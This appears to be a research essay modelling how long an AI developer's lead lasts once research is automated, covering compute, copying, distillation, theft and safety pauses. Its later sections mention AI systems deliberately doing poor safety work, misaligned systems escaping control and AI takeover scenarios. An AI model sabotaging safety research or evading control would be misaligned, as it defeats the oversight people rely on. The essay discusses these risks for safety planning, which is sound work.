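Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader has a million H100-equivalents and uses 64% of them for capabilities research, while the follower has 1.5 million and uses 40%. The follower has 50% more computing power in total but uses slightly less for capabilities research, 600,000 H100-equivalents compared with the leader's 640,000.

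Peak computing speed is an imperfect measure of how many AI researchers a project can run, because running an agent also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. If two projects have the same total peak speed, the one with the newest chips can probably run many more AI researchers than the one with older chips.

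### The formula

At any given software level, a project with twice the chips can run twice as many AI researchers and give each the same compute for experiments. This doubles its research input, but because some work is duplicated, its pace rises only by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is the parallel-work exponent.

Let c be the leader's research compute divided by the follower's. At every software level the follower moves c^λ times more slowly than the leader did, so any stretch that took the leader T months takes the follower c^λ × T months. If the follower starts the stretch L₀ months late, the calendar lead at the end is

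L = L₀ + (c^λ − 1) × T

It doesn't matter whether research accelerated or slowed down along the way. Only the total time counts, provided that c stays the same.

If λ is 0.5, doubling the chips makes research about 1.41 times as fast. If the leader in the running example has twice the follower's chips, each month of the leader's research after full automation adds about 0.41 months to its three-month lead. The follower is 5.5 months behind in reaching the level the leader had six months after full automation, and 8 months behind in reaching the leader's twelve-month level.

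If the follower has twice the chips, c is 0.5, and the follower needs only 0.71 months for each month of the leader's run. The three-month lead shrinks by 0.29 months per month and disappears after a little over ten months (3 / 0.29). If the leader reaches its goal sooner than that, it gets there before the follower.

The next table applies this to a run that covers five years of progress at the old pace.

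| Leader's average pace | Length of the leader's run | Final lead if the leader has twice the chips | Final lead if the follower has twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 3 months | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 5.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 8.0 months | Follower ahead by 0.5 months |
| 2 times | 30 months | 15.4 months | Follower ahead by 5.8 months |

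The project that starts first therefore has the advantage over one with more chips if the acceleration is very fast, but not if it is slow. At the fourfold pace that Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply, the leader would have made about 3.4 years of progress by the time a follower with twice the chips caught up.

Unequal computing power also changes the effective lead. After the leader has run at a steady tenfold pace for six months, the lead would be 2.5 years if both had the same number of chips, 3.2 years if the leader had twice as many, and 1.5 years if the follower did.

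These figures compare software only. At the same software level, a project with twice the chips has twice the effective compute, which is worth a little under four months of progress at the old pace. A project moving at ten times that pace makes the same progress in about eleven days, so the extra chips matter much less than the difference in research speed.

#### Which value of λ to use

The simulation in the previous section used a middle value of 0.3, which is too low for comparing projects with unequal computing power. Forethought gets that figure by multiplying λ by labour's share of research input, because on a fixed stock of chips, better software adds researchers but no compute for experiments. A project with more chips gets more of both, so the full λ applies. If labour's share is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, 0.3 corresponds to a full λ of about 0.55.

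The right value of λ is still very uncertain. If λ is 0.3, a follower with twice the chips can overtake only if the leader's run lasts at least 16 months. Greenblatt's formula doesn't account for duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1, and the follower then catches up after six months. AI researchers can share results instantly and might waste less effort than people do, but thousands of copies of one model might all have the same idea.

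### How the leading American companies compare

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five companies were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column, calculated from the central estimates, shows how fast each would do research compared with OpenAI if all five used the same share of their compute for research and λ were 0.5.

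| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Research pace relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 0.95 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 0.83 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 0.76 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 0.59 |

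Suppose Anthropic automated its research a month before OpenAI. With these stocks of chips, OpenAI would catch up in a little under six months. But the chip figures are a year old. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. If chips have grown at the same rate as spending, Anthropic now has about 90% as many as OpenAI, and a one-month lead would last nearly two years.

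The share of compute that goes to research could reverse the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. If Anthropic's research share is two-thirds and OpenAI's is still a half, Anthropic would have about 1.2 times OpenAI's research compute, and its lead would grow. The direction of the correction is therefore unclear for these two companies.

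So far, compute has also been a poor predictor of which company is ahead. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but much weaker models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a cutting-edge model and judges that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, have achieved little with it. (Google has done better since.) The article blames poor management at Meta and staff departures at xAI. Full automation should make such problems matter less, since a struggling company could replace its missing researchers with AI, but somebody would still have to decide what the chips should work on.

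### The United States and China

The difference between countries is much larger. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, about seven times China's share of about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

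With c at 7.2 and λ at 0.5, an American project would do research 2.7 times as fast as a Chinese one. An initial lead of five or six months would grow to about 16 months over a six-month run. This explains why people who want a longer American lead emphasize export controls so much.

But countries don't do AI research as single projects, so the ratio between the leading companies could be quite different. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government put all of China's chips into one project, that project would have roughly as many as OpenAI had, or at worst about two-thirds. Over the same six-month run, the American lead would then grow by at most six weeks. If the US government pooled American chips too, the ratio would return to about seven. So whether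 either government pools its country's chips could matter more to the lead than another year of ordinary investment.

### Kaplan on algorithms and chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains evidence that might seem to make chips less important. The paper mainly discusses whether AI companies could limit their pace by agreeing to cap how well models predict text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

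That is a small amount of computing for a company of Anthropic's size. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Even at a third of that speed, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 operations in about three days. Most of the research compute must therefore go to something other than these models' final training runs. Epoch AI found that research and experiments also took most of the compute that OpenAI didn't use to serve customers in 2024.

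This is why Kaplan can also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips have mattered more for finding better algorithms than for training bigger models, and c measures their use in finding algorithms. The size of a company's largest training run is a poor guide to its research effort.

Kaplan's account also affects the progress multiplier. The earlier calculations assumed that software supplied half of AI progress before automation. If it supplied 70%, a tenfold speed-up in software would make overall progress 7.3 times as fast instead of 5.5. However, the past software gains came while companies' stocks of chips were growing several-fold a year, so those gains are open to the same doubt as the historical estimates of r.

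If a frontier model needs so little training compute, a follower that already has the right methods doesn't need many chips to build one. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that this undermines proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that the 10^26 figure covers most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest ones. Either way, the formula applies to a follower that has to discover the methods itself.

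### When the ratio changes

The formula assumes that c stays fixed for the whole run, but companies can change it quickly.

A follower that uses half of its chips to serve customers could move most of those chips to research within days. Raising the share used for research from 50% to 90% would multiply its research compute by 1.8 and its pace by about 1.3. A company with other income could sustain the lost revenue for longer than one that pays for its chips by selling AI. The leader could do the same, in which case c might hardly change.

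Companies also rent chips to each other. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on the December 2025 figures, transferring that site alone would increase Anthropic's compute by a quarter and halve SpaceXAI's. If nothing else changed, the ratio of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's would rise from 1.9 to 4.7.

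Such deals are possible because Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI calculates from its chip ownership data that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and DeepMind was using well under half of them. If Google gave DeepMind all of its chips, OpenAI's December stock would be 0.44 times as large as DeepMind's, and a one-month lead for OpenAI would last about three months. Google would have to break contracts with its cloud customers, including Anthropic, which would lose chips as a result.

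However, a project that needs more chips quickly may struggle to rent them. Demand was so high in the first half of 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. If a country automated its AI research and nobody else could buy extra chips, the existing division of compute would matter even more.

Growth in chip supply can shorten a lead even when both projects always have equal stocks. The follower reaches each software level later than the leader did, and by then it has more chips than the leader had at that level. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If both projects' compute in the running example grew at that rate, with λ at 0.5, the three-month lead would fall to 2.2 months at the software level the leader reaches after six months, and to 1.6 months at the level it reaches after a year. If software progressed very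 quickly, there would be little time for new chips to arrive, and the lead would stay close to three months.

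## Adjusting for what the follower copies, learns or steals

So far we have assumed that the follower makes all its own progress. Real followers also read papers, hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers and sometimes steal. The simplest case is Kokotajlo's "strong wind", in which nearly all progress is shared. Private ideas that would have kept the leader a year ahead at the old pace keep it only about five weeks ahead once shared progress runs ten times faster.

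A leader that has automated its research should also find private ideas faster. Its lead then depends on whether it finds them faster than the follower gets hold of them.

### A simple model of copying

The effective lead, G, grows by the difference between the two projects' own speeds and shrinks as the follower copies:

yearly change in G = (leader's own speed − follower's own speed) − σ × G

Here σ is the rate at which copying closes the gap. If σ is 2 and the two projects' own speeds are equal, copying halves the gap about every four months. The model multiplies σ by the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

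Suppose the leader's own research runs at 10 times the old pace and the follower's at 6 times, perhaps because the follower has fewer chips. If σ is 2, the gap stops growing at two effective years, because copying then narrows it by four effective years per calendar year, as fast as the leader's extra speed widens it. With copying, the follower also moves at 10 times the old pace, so it can cover the two years in about 2.4 months. The table starts from a lead of three months.

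| Months | Effective lead in years, no copying | σ = 2 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 4.25 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 8.25 | 1.97 | 0.20 |

In the last column, automation also makes copying ten times faster. The lead then settles at 0.2 effective years, which the follower can cover in about a week.

Once the gap has settled, the calendar lead in years is

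L = (1 − f) / σ

where f is the follower's own speed as a fraction of the leader's. The pace of research has dropped out. If both projects become ten times faster and copying continues at its usual rate, the calendar lead settles where it would have settled anyway, and the effective lead is ten times larger. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the effective lead settles at its old size and the calendar lead at a tenth of its old length. So for each way of copying, we need to know whether automation speeds it up.

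The formula also gives a rough value of σ for today. With seven times the compute, an American project would do research about 2.7 times as fast as a Chinese one, so f is 0.37. If copying is what has kept the lag at five or six months, σ is about 1.4. The gap between individual companies can be wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. A tenfold gap would put σ at about 1.5. Both values are probably too high, because the calculation counts everything besides chips that keeps Chinese companies close, including their own skill, as copying.

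For two American companies with nearly equal chips, f might be 0.9. If σ is 2, the lead would settle at under three weeks, which is consistent with the measured range of 0 to 2 months.

Copying changes the running example a lot, because its two projects are otherwise identical. With σ at 2, the follower reaches full automation after five and a half weeks instead of three months. The effective lead peaks at about 1.1 years instead of 2.5. By month 6, the effective lead has fallen to half a year, and the follower is about two weeks behind in calendar time.

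### Publication and imitation

A published method saves the follower the work of discovering it. Even an unexplained result helps, because rivals learn from it that something is possible and worth the effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

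AI systems should make this kind of imitation faster, since they can read every paper and try many ways of filling in the missing details. But the follower still has to train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months, though it could be quicker. If a frontier model needs 10^26 operations, a company with a tenth of the chips Anthropic had in December 2025 could train one in about a month. At a tenfold pace, the leader would still make ten months of progress in that month.

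The leaders can also copy the followers, since the large American companies read the academic literature and can use the methods that DeepSeek publishes. Copying hasn't replaced the followers' own research. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

The leader largely controls how much it publishes. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show that companies already hold back findings that might help competitors. They would have more reason to do so if one month of research produced as much progress as ten months do now.

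### Staff moves

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and which problems aren't worth more time. Some move from companies with more compute to companies with less, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leaders also attract researchers because they have more money and chips. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Between the United States and China, staff moves may well help the leader more than the follower.

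Hiring alone doesn't seem to close a gap quickly. Meta recruited heavily for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its models were still well behind Anthropic's.

Automation probably won't make people change jobs more often. If research runs ten times faster, someone who leaves after three months could take with them what would now be two and a half years' worth of findings, but they would probably have read only a small part of what the AI systems discovered. I expect job changes to close a smaller share of the gap each year than they do now.

 

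### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation gives the follower finished abilities without showing it how the leader produced them. It can begin within hours of a release. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it watched MiniMax collect Claude's answers while MiniMax was still training the model that would use them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

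The reported scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by September it had linked seven to such campaigns and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations against Moonshot.

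The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and write that it significantly shortens development, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some details look careless. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both had come out, though the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

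The number of exchanges doesn't show how much progress the follower gained from them. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold in compute across many abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three- to fivefold saving is worth about six to eight months of progress at the old pace. The amount of data isn't the obstacle. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

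The history of the gap supports the distillation theory less than one might expect. SCSP, an American think tank that is worried about distillation, gives approximate scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The earliest date the security agencies can establish for the distillation campaigns is late 2024, when most of that period had passed. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were under way. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

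Some of the companies also used Claude as a research assistant. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used it to work on model architecture and training environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and to score and filter training data. In the model, this raises the follower's speed as well as σ, so a leader that sells access to a good AI researcher shares part of its speed-up with the followers who use it.

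Whether distillation keeps up with automated research depends mostly on what the leader releases. A follower needs access to a model to copy its answers, and Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't open to the public. If the leader uses each new model internally for two months before selling it, distillation can't bring the follower closer than two months behind.

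### Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can immediately run, modify or study the model, or use its outputs to train another. For example, the American start-up Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia Capital. The terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way.

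Open-weight releases mainly help projects that are behind the best open model, because the best weights stay private. They can bring a distant follower to within a few months of the frontier, but no closer. They also weaken attempts to stop distillation. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that good open-weight teachers remove the need for access to Claude or GPT. If one company distills the leader's model and publishes the weights of the resulting model, everyone else can use them too.

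Downloading a published model takes hours at most, so followers can already copy one about as fast as possible. Whether they can keep doing so depends on whether companies keep publishing their models. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Baidu have both changed their policies on openness. A company that had automated its research would have a strong reason to stop publishing its models.

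### Theft

Stolen weights give the follower a working copy of the leader's model, and stolen code gives it the methods for building the next one. If the model can do AI research, the follower gains the leader's automated researchers and can run as many copies of them as its chips allow.

Theft happens in jumps, so a steady σ describes it badly. For the projects with own speeds of 10 and 6, with no other copying, the leader is 2.25 effective years ahead after six months. If the follower then steals everything, the lead drops to zero, but three months later the leader's extra chips have put it one effective year ahead. One complete theft every two years would have the same average effect as a σ of 0.5, but in any given six months the follower would steal either everything or nothing.

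AI is speeding up the theft of digital information in general. Anthropic describes lone operators attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, intruders were stealing a software company's data in bulk within hours of first getting into its systems. In another, a group with apparent links to the Russian state stole a drone maker's proprietary software and worked out much of the product's design in days.

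These victims weren't AI companies, which may be better defended. Defenders have AI too. With Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. If a follower has a good chance of stealing the leader's weights, every other estimate in this calculation could be irrelevant.

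### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the smuggling or foreign rental of American chips. With that lead, a Chinese company would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic called for tighter controls again in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

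Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies, since they would hold back competitors that sell cheaper models. But its estimate isn't absurd. If distillation is worth six to eight months, adding that to a lag of five or six months gives 11 to 14 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range.

The copying model gives a similar result, and in it, reducing copying lengthens the lead more than chip controls alone. With f at 0.37, the lead settles at 12 months if σ falls by a little over half, from 1.4 to about 0.63, and at 24 months if it falls by more than three-quarters. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger chip restrictions would give America about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Raising the ratio from seven to eleven would lengthen the settled lead by less than three weeks if copying continued as before. Even if Chinese companies could make no progress of their own,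 copying at today's rate would keep them within about nine months. However, Anthropic argues that distillation itself needs a good supply of chips, so tighter controls might reduce σ too.

All this assumes that copying explains why Chinese companies are close behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* questions this, arguing that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for some companies and would hurt independent ones most. Large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data of their own. If that is right, f is higher than their chips suggest, σ is lower, and ending distillation would add less than the calculation above implies.

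The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticizes the claim more broadly in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has heard since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away, and argues that if it takes a decade or more to affect national power, export controls may do more harm than good by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and questions whether Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books, should complain about distillation. A reader replied that the essay hardly considers that AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. This seems to be the main disagreement. If automation brings years of progress within months, a new Chinese chip industry would arrive too late to matter, and Ding's main objection to the controls would be much weaker.

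### Whether secrecy gets easier

Automation could make secrets easier to keep. Hundreds of researchers at a company now know its methods, and they have friends at other companies and often go to work there. If AI systems did the research, a few dozen people might be enough to direct it, so fewer people could take the methods to a competitor. Kokotajlo relied on a similar argument in 2019 but has since become unsure whether slower leaks would be enough to keep leads, measured in calendar time, from shrinking.

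Faster research makes each month of secrecy more valuable, but it doesn't make secrets last longer. People who make this argument often add that the field will advance so quickly that whatever leaks will be obsolete, which is true of the effective lead. Suppose every method leaks six months after the leader discovers it and the follower can use it at once. At the old pace, the follower is at most half a year of progress behind, while at a tenfold pace it could be behind by what used to be five years of progress. The calendar lead can't exceed six months in either case.

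Secrecy also costs the leader money, because keeping its best models to itself means giving up income that could pay for chips. That loss is easier to bear for three months than for three years. A small, automated project also concentrates its secrets. Copying the weights of its AI researcher gives a thief the whole workforce, while hiring away one of several hundred human researchers gives a rival only a fraction of what the company knows.

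For a run of a few months, a σ of about 1 seems reasonable for a leader that keeps its best systems internal, and about 2 for one that continues to sell them. With own speeds of 10 and 6, the effective lead after six months would be 1.7 years in the first case and 1.4 years in the second. A successful theft would change the lead far more than this difference in σ does, so an estimator should give it a separate probability instead of including it in σ.

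## Working out what the lead is worth if the leader slows down

The calculations so far assume that the leader works as fast as it can. A leader that doesn't trust its own AI systems might prefer to stop improving them for a while and work on making them safe. If it is three months ahead when it stops, the follower catches up in about three calendar months, however many effective years the gap is worth.

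The table shows the running example with a two-month pause starting at different times. Effective leads are in months of progress at the old pace.

| When the pause starts | Effective lead at the start | Effective lead when the pause ends | Effective lead a month after that | Calendar lead after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day the leader automates | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 month |
| One month later | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1 month |
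| Three months later | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 month |

The follower gains only 2 months of old-pace progress during the pause if the leader pauses on the day it automates, but 20 months if the leader pauses three months later. Either way, the leader has one month of calendar lead left, so the multiplier hardly affects how long it can stop without losing its lead. The multiplier does affect how much the leader can get done before it starts again.

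### What a two-month pause yields

Suppose a developer with a three-month lead pauses for two months to do safety research, and AI makes that research ten times faster, like the rest of AI research. The developer gets 20 months of safety research done at the old pace and still has a one-month lead. Before automation, the same pause would have used up just as much of the lead and produced only two months of research.

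Without a pause, the leader could do the same 20 months of safety research, but its systems would also advance by 20 months. Pausing lets safety work catch up and frees chips for it. If safety research had a tenth of the leader's research compute before the pause and all of it during the pause, then with the parallel-work exponent λ at 0.5, it would speed up by a further factor of about three. That estimate is probably optimistic, since a safety team may not have enough good experiments ready to use ten times the chips.

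A bigger problem is that AI won't speed up all of the work. By Amdahl's law, even a small slow part makes a large difference:

| Share of safety work that AI does ten times faster | Old-pace safety research in two months |
|---|---|
| All of it | 20 months |
| 90% | 10.5 months |
| 80% | 7.1 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months |

Much of the slow part is likely to be checking. If people don't yet trust the AI systems doing the research, they have to understand the results before relying on them, because a system with its own goals might do poor safety work on purpose. Smarter systems wouldn't help much if people had to hold them back until they understood the last batch of results. Computers also can't check the answers to some questions, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour afterwards. METR has found models weak at designing evaluations.

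Other work takes a fixed amount of time. If a safety fix requires retraining the model and the training run takes a month, retraining uses up half the pause. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that test periods may have to get longer as models improve, because some faults show up only when a system works for a long time or many copies work together. AI also can't do much to speed up legislation or negotiations with foreign governments.

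### Plans that depend on a lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The last column of the table assumes AI does 80% of safety work ten times faster.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work | Equivalent at the old pace |
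|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 36 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 3.6 to 11 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 7 to 32 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | Depends on the little compute the team gets |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are personal judgements, but they show how much he thinks the extra time is worth.

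The present lead of 0 to 2 months between top American companies reaches only the bottom of Plan C's range. The American lead over China, five or six months, is in the middle, but a company that stopped to use that lead would fall behind its American rivals unless they stopped too.

A rough roadmap for Plan C accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends what governments should do about AI. The roadmap assumes that a company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of those months. The company keeps developing its systems until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if they can be trusted. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to put in charge.

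The reason to wait that long is the same as in the running example. A month's pause uses up the same amount of the lead whenever it comes, but more capable systems get more done in it. Waiting is also risky, because the company has to keep control of increasingly capable systems that might be misaligned. The roadmap allows for an earlier slowdown if control looks likely to fail, or if the follower depends so heavily on copying that it would slow down along with the leader. Even if the company follows the plan, the roadmap considers an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome.

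The company keeps some of its lead for after the pause because careful development may still be slower than reckless development. Suppose the leader in the running example restarts with a one-month lead, and its safety measures then limit it to 7.5 times the old pace while the follower runs at 10 times. The gap is 10 months of progress at the old pace and shrinks by 2.5 months each month, so the follower catches up after four months. If the leader hadn't paused, its three-month lead would have lasted a year at those speeds. A leader that uses its whole lead on the pause would fall behind as soon as such measures slowed it down.

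*AI 2040* describes a Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither country gives up a lead over the other, because both raise the permitted level of AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they stop at about the level of top human experts and use such systems for roughly ten years, partly to solve alignment. Even this pause has a time limit, because the scenario assumes that inspectors can find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. The pause therefore uses up the countries' joint lead over any project that cheats. The agreement could also collapse sooner, as arms-control treaties have.

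### The race in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a much shorter lead. In mid-2026, China is about six months behind OpenBrain, the American leader. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. That model can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, so the theft also speeds up China's research. By August, China is two months behind.

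OpenBrain then finds evidence that its newest system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the system because China is so close behind, and humans eventually lose control. In the slowdown ending, it stops using the system and brings in outside researchers, while the US government pools other American companies' computing power in OpenBrain's project.

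Pooling can win back the lead lost in a pause, but slowly. A leader with twice the follower's research compute gains about 0.41 months of lead per month of research, so it needs nearly five months to make up for a two-month pause. If the follower could catch up in less time than the pause lasts, the leader would have to start pooling before the pause to stay ahead throughout. Pooling also keeps American rivals from overtaking a company that pauses, which may matter more than the extra chips when those rivals are only weeks behind.

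### Amodei's waiting period

A company can also slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause but proposes legally requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each new model doubles the pace of research. During a 60-day wait, the old model does as much research as the new one would have done in 30 days, so the next model arrives 30 days late. After four such models, the total delay is about four months.

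Detailed modelling gives a similar result. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that this is far less than Amodei hoped for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

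Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland makes the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

If a company waited and its rivals didn't, its calendar lead would shrink by roughly the length of these delays. An American company that waited alone would lose about two months by the time it automated its research, which is all the lead it is likely to have. If every American company waited and China didn't, a lead of five or six months would shrink to three or four by full automation, and to between zero and two and a half by the white-collar milestone.

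So a single company's present lead can't cover the wait, but the United States' lead probably could until about the point of full automation. Amodei thinks the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That seems right for a wait of this length. Lifland, however, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research, and all current leads are much shorter than that. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. On this view, an early pause could be worthwhile even though AI can't yet speed up safety research very much.

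A legal waiting period would need a clear starting point, since developers update their models continually. annawang proposes that a company file a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. annawang would let the company keep training from that version in the meantime, because a ban might lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the wait and come into use all at once.

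#### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and could lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Lifland estimates that maintaining the wait would set Anthropic back about two weeks by full automation and four weeks by the white-collar milestone. A company with a month's lead could lose two weeks and still be ahead, though it would lose half its lead.

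Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

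Both could be right. Anthropic may lose six weeks measured by release dates, but its research ability hardly suffers because its researchers and AI systems keep finding better methods during the delay. For the same reason, delaying a training run gives much less time for safety than stopping research would.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Plan C needs a company that is willing to give up most of its lead. *AI 2027*'s race ending shows how a close rival can discourage that, and the roadmap predicts that real companies will behave less reasonably than it recommends. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company that claims to take the risk seriously, though only ten of its employees are really worried about it. Those ten might get some computing power for safety work, as in Plan D, but they couldn't order a pause.

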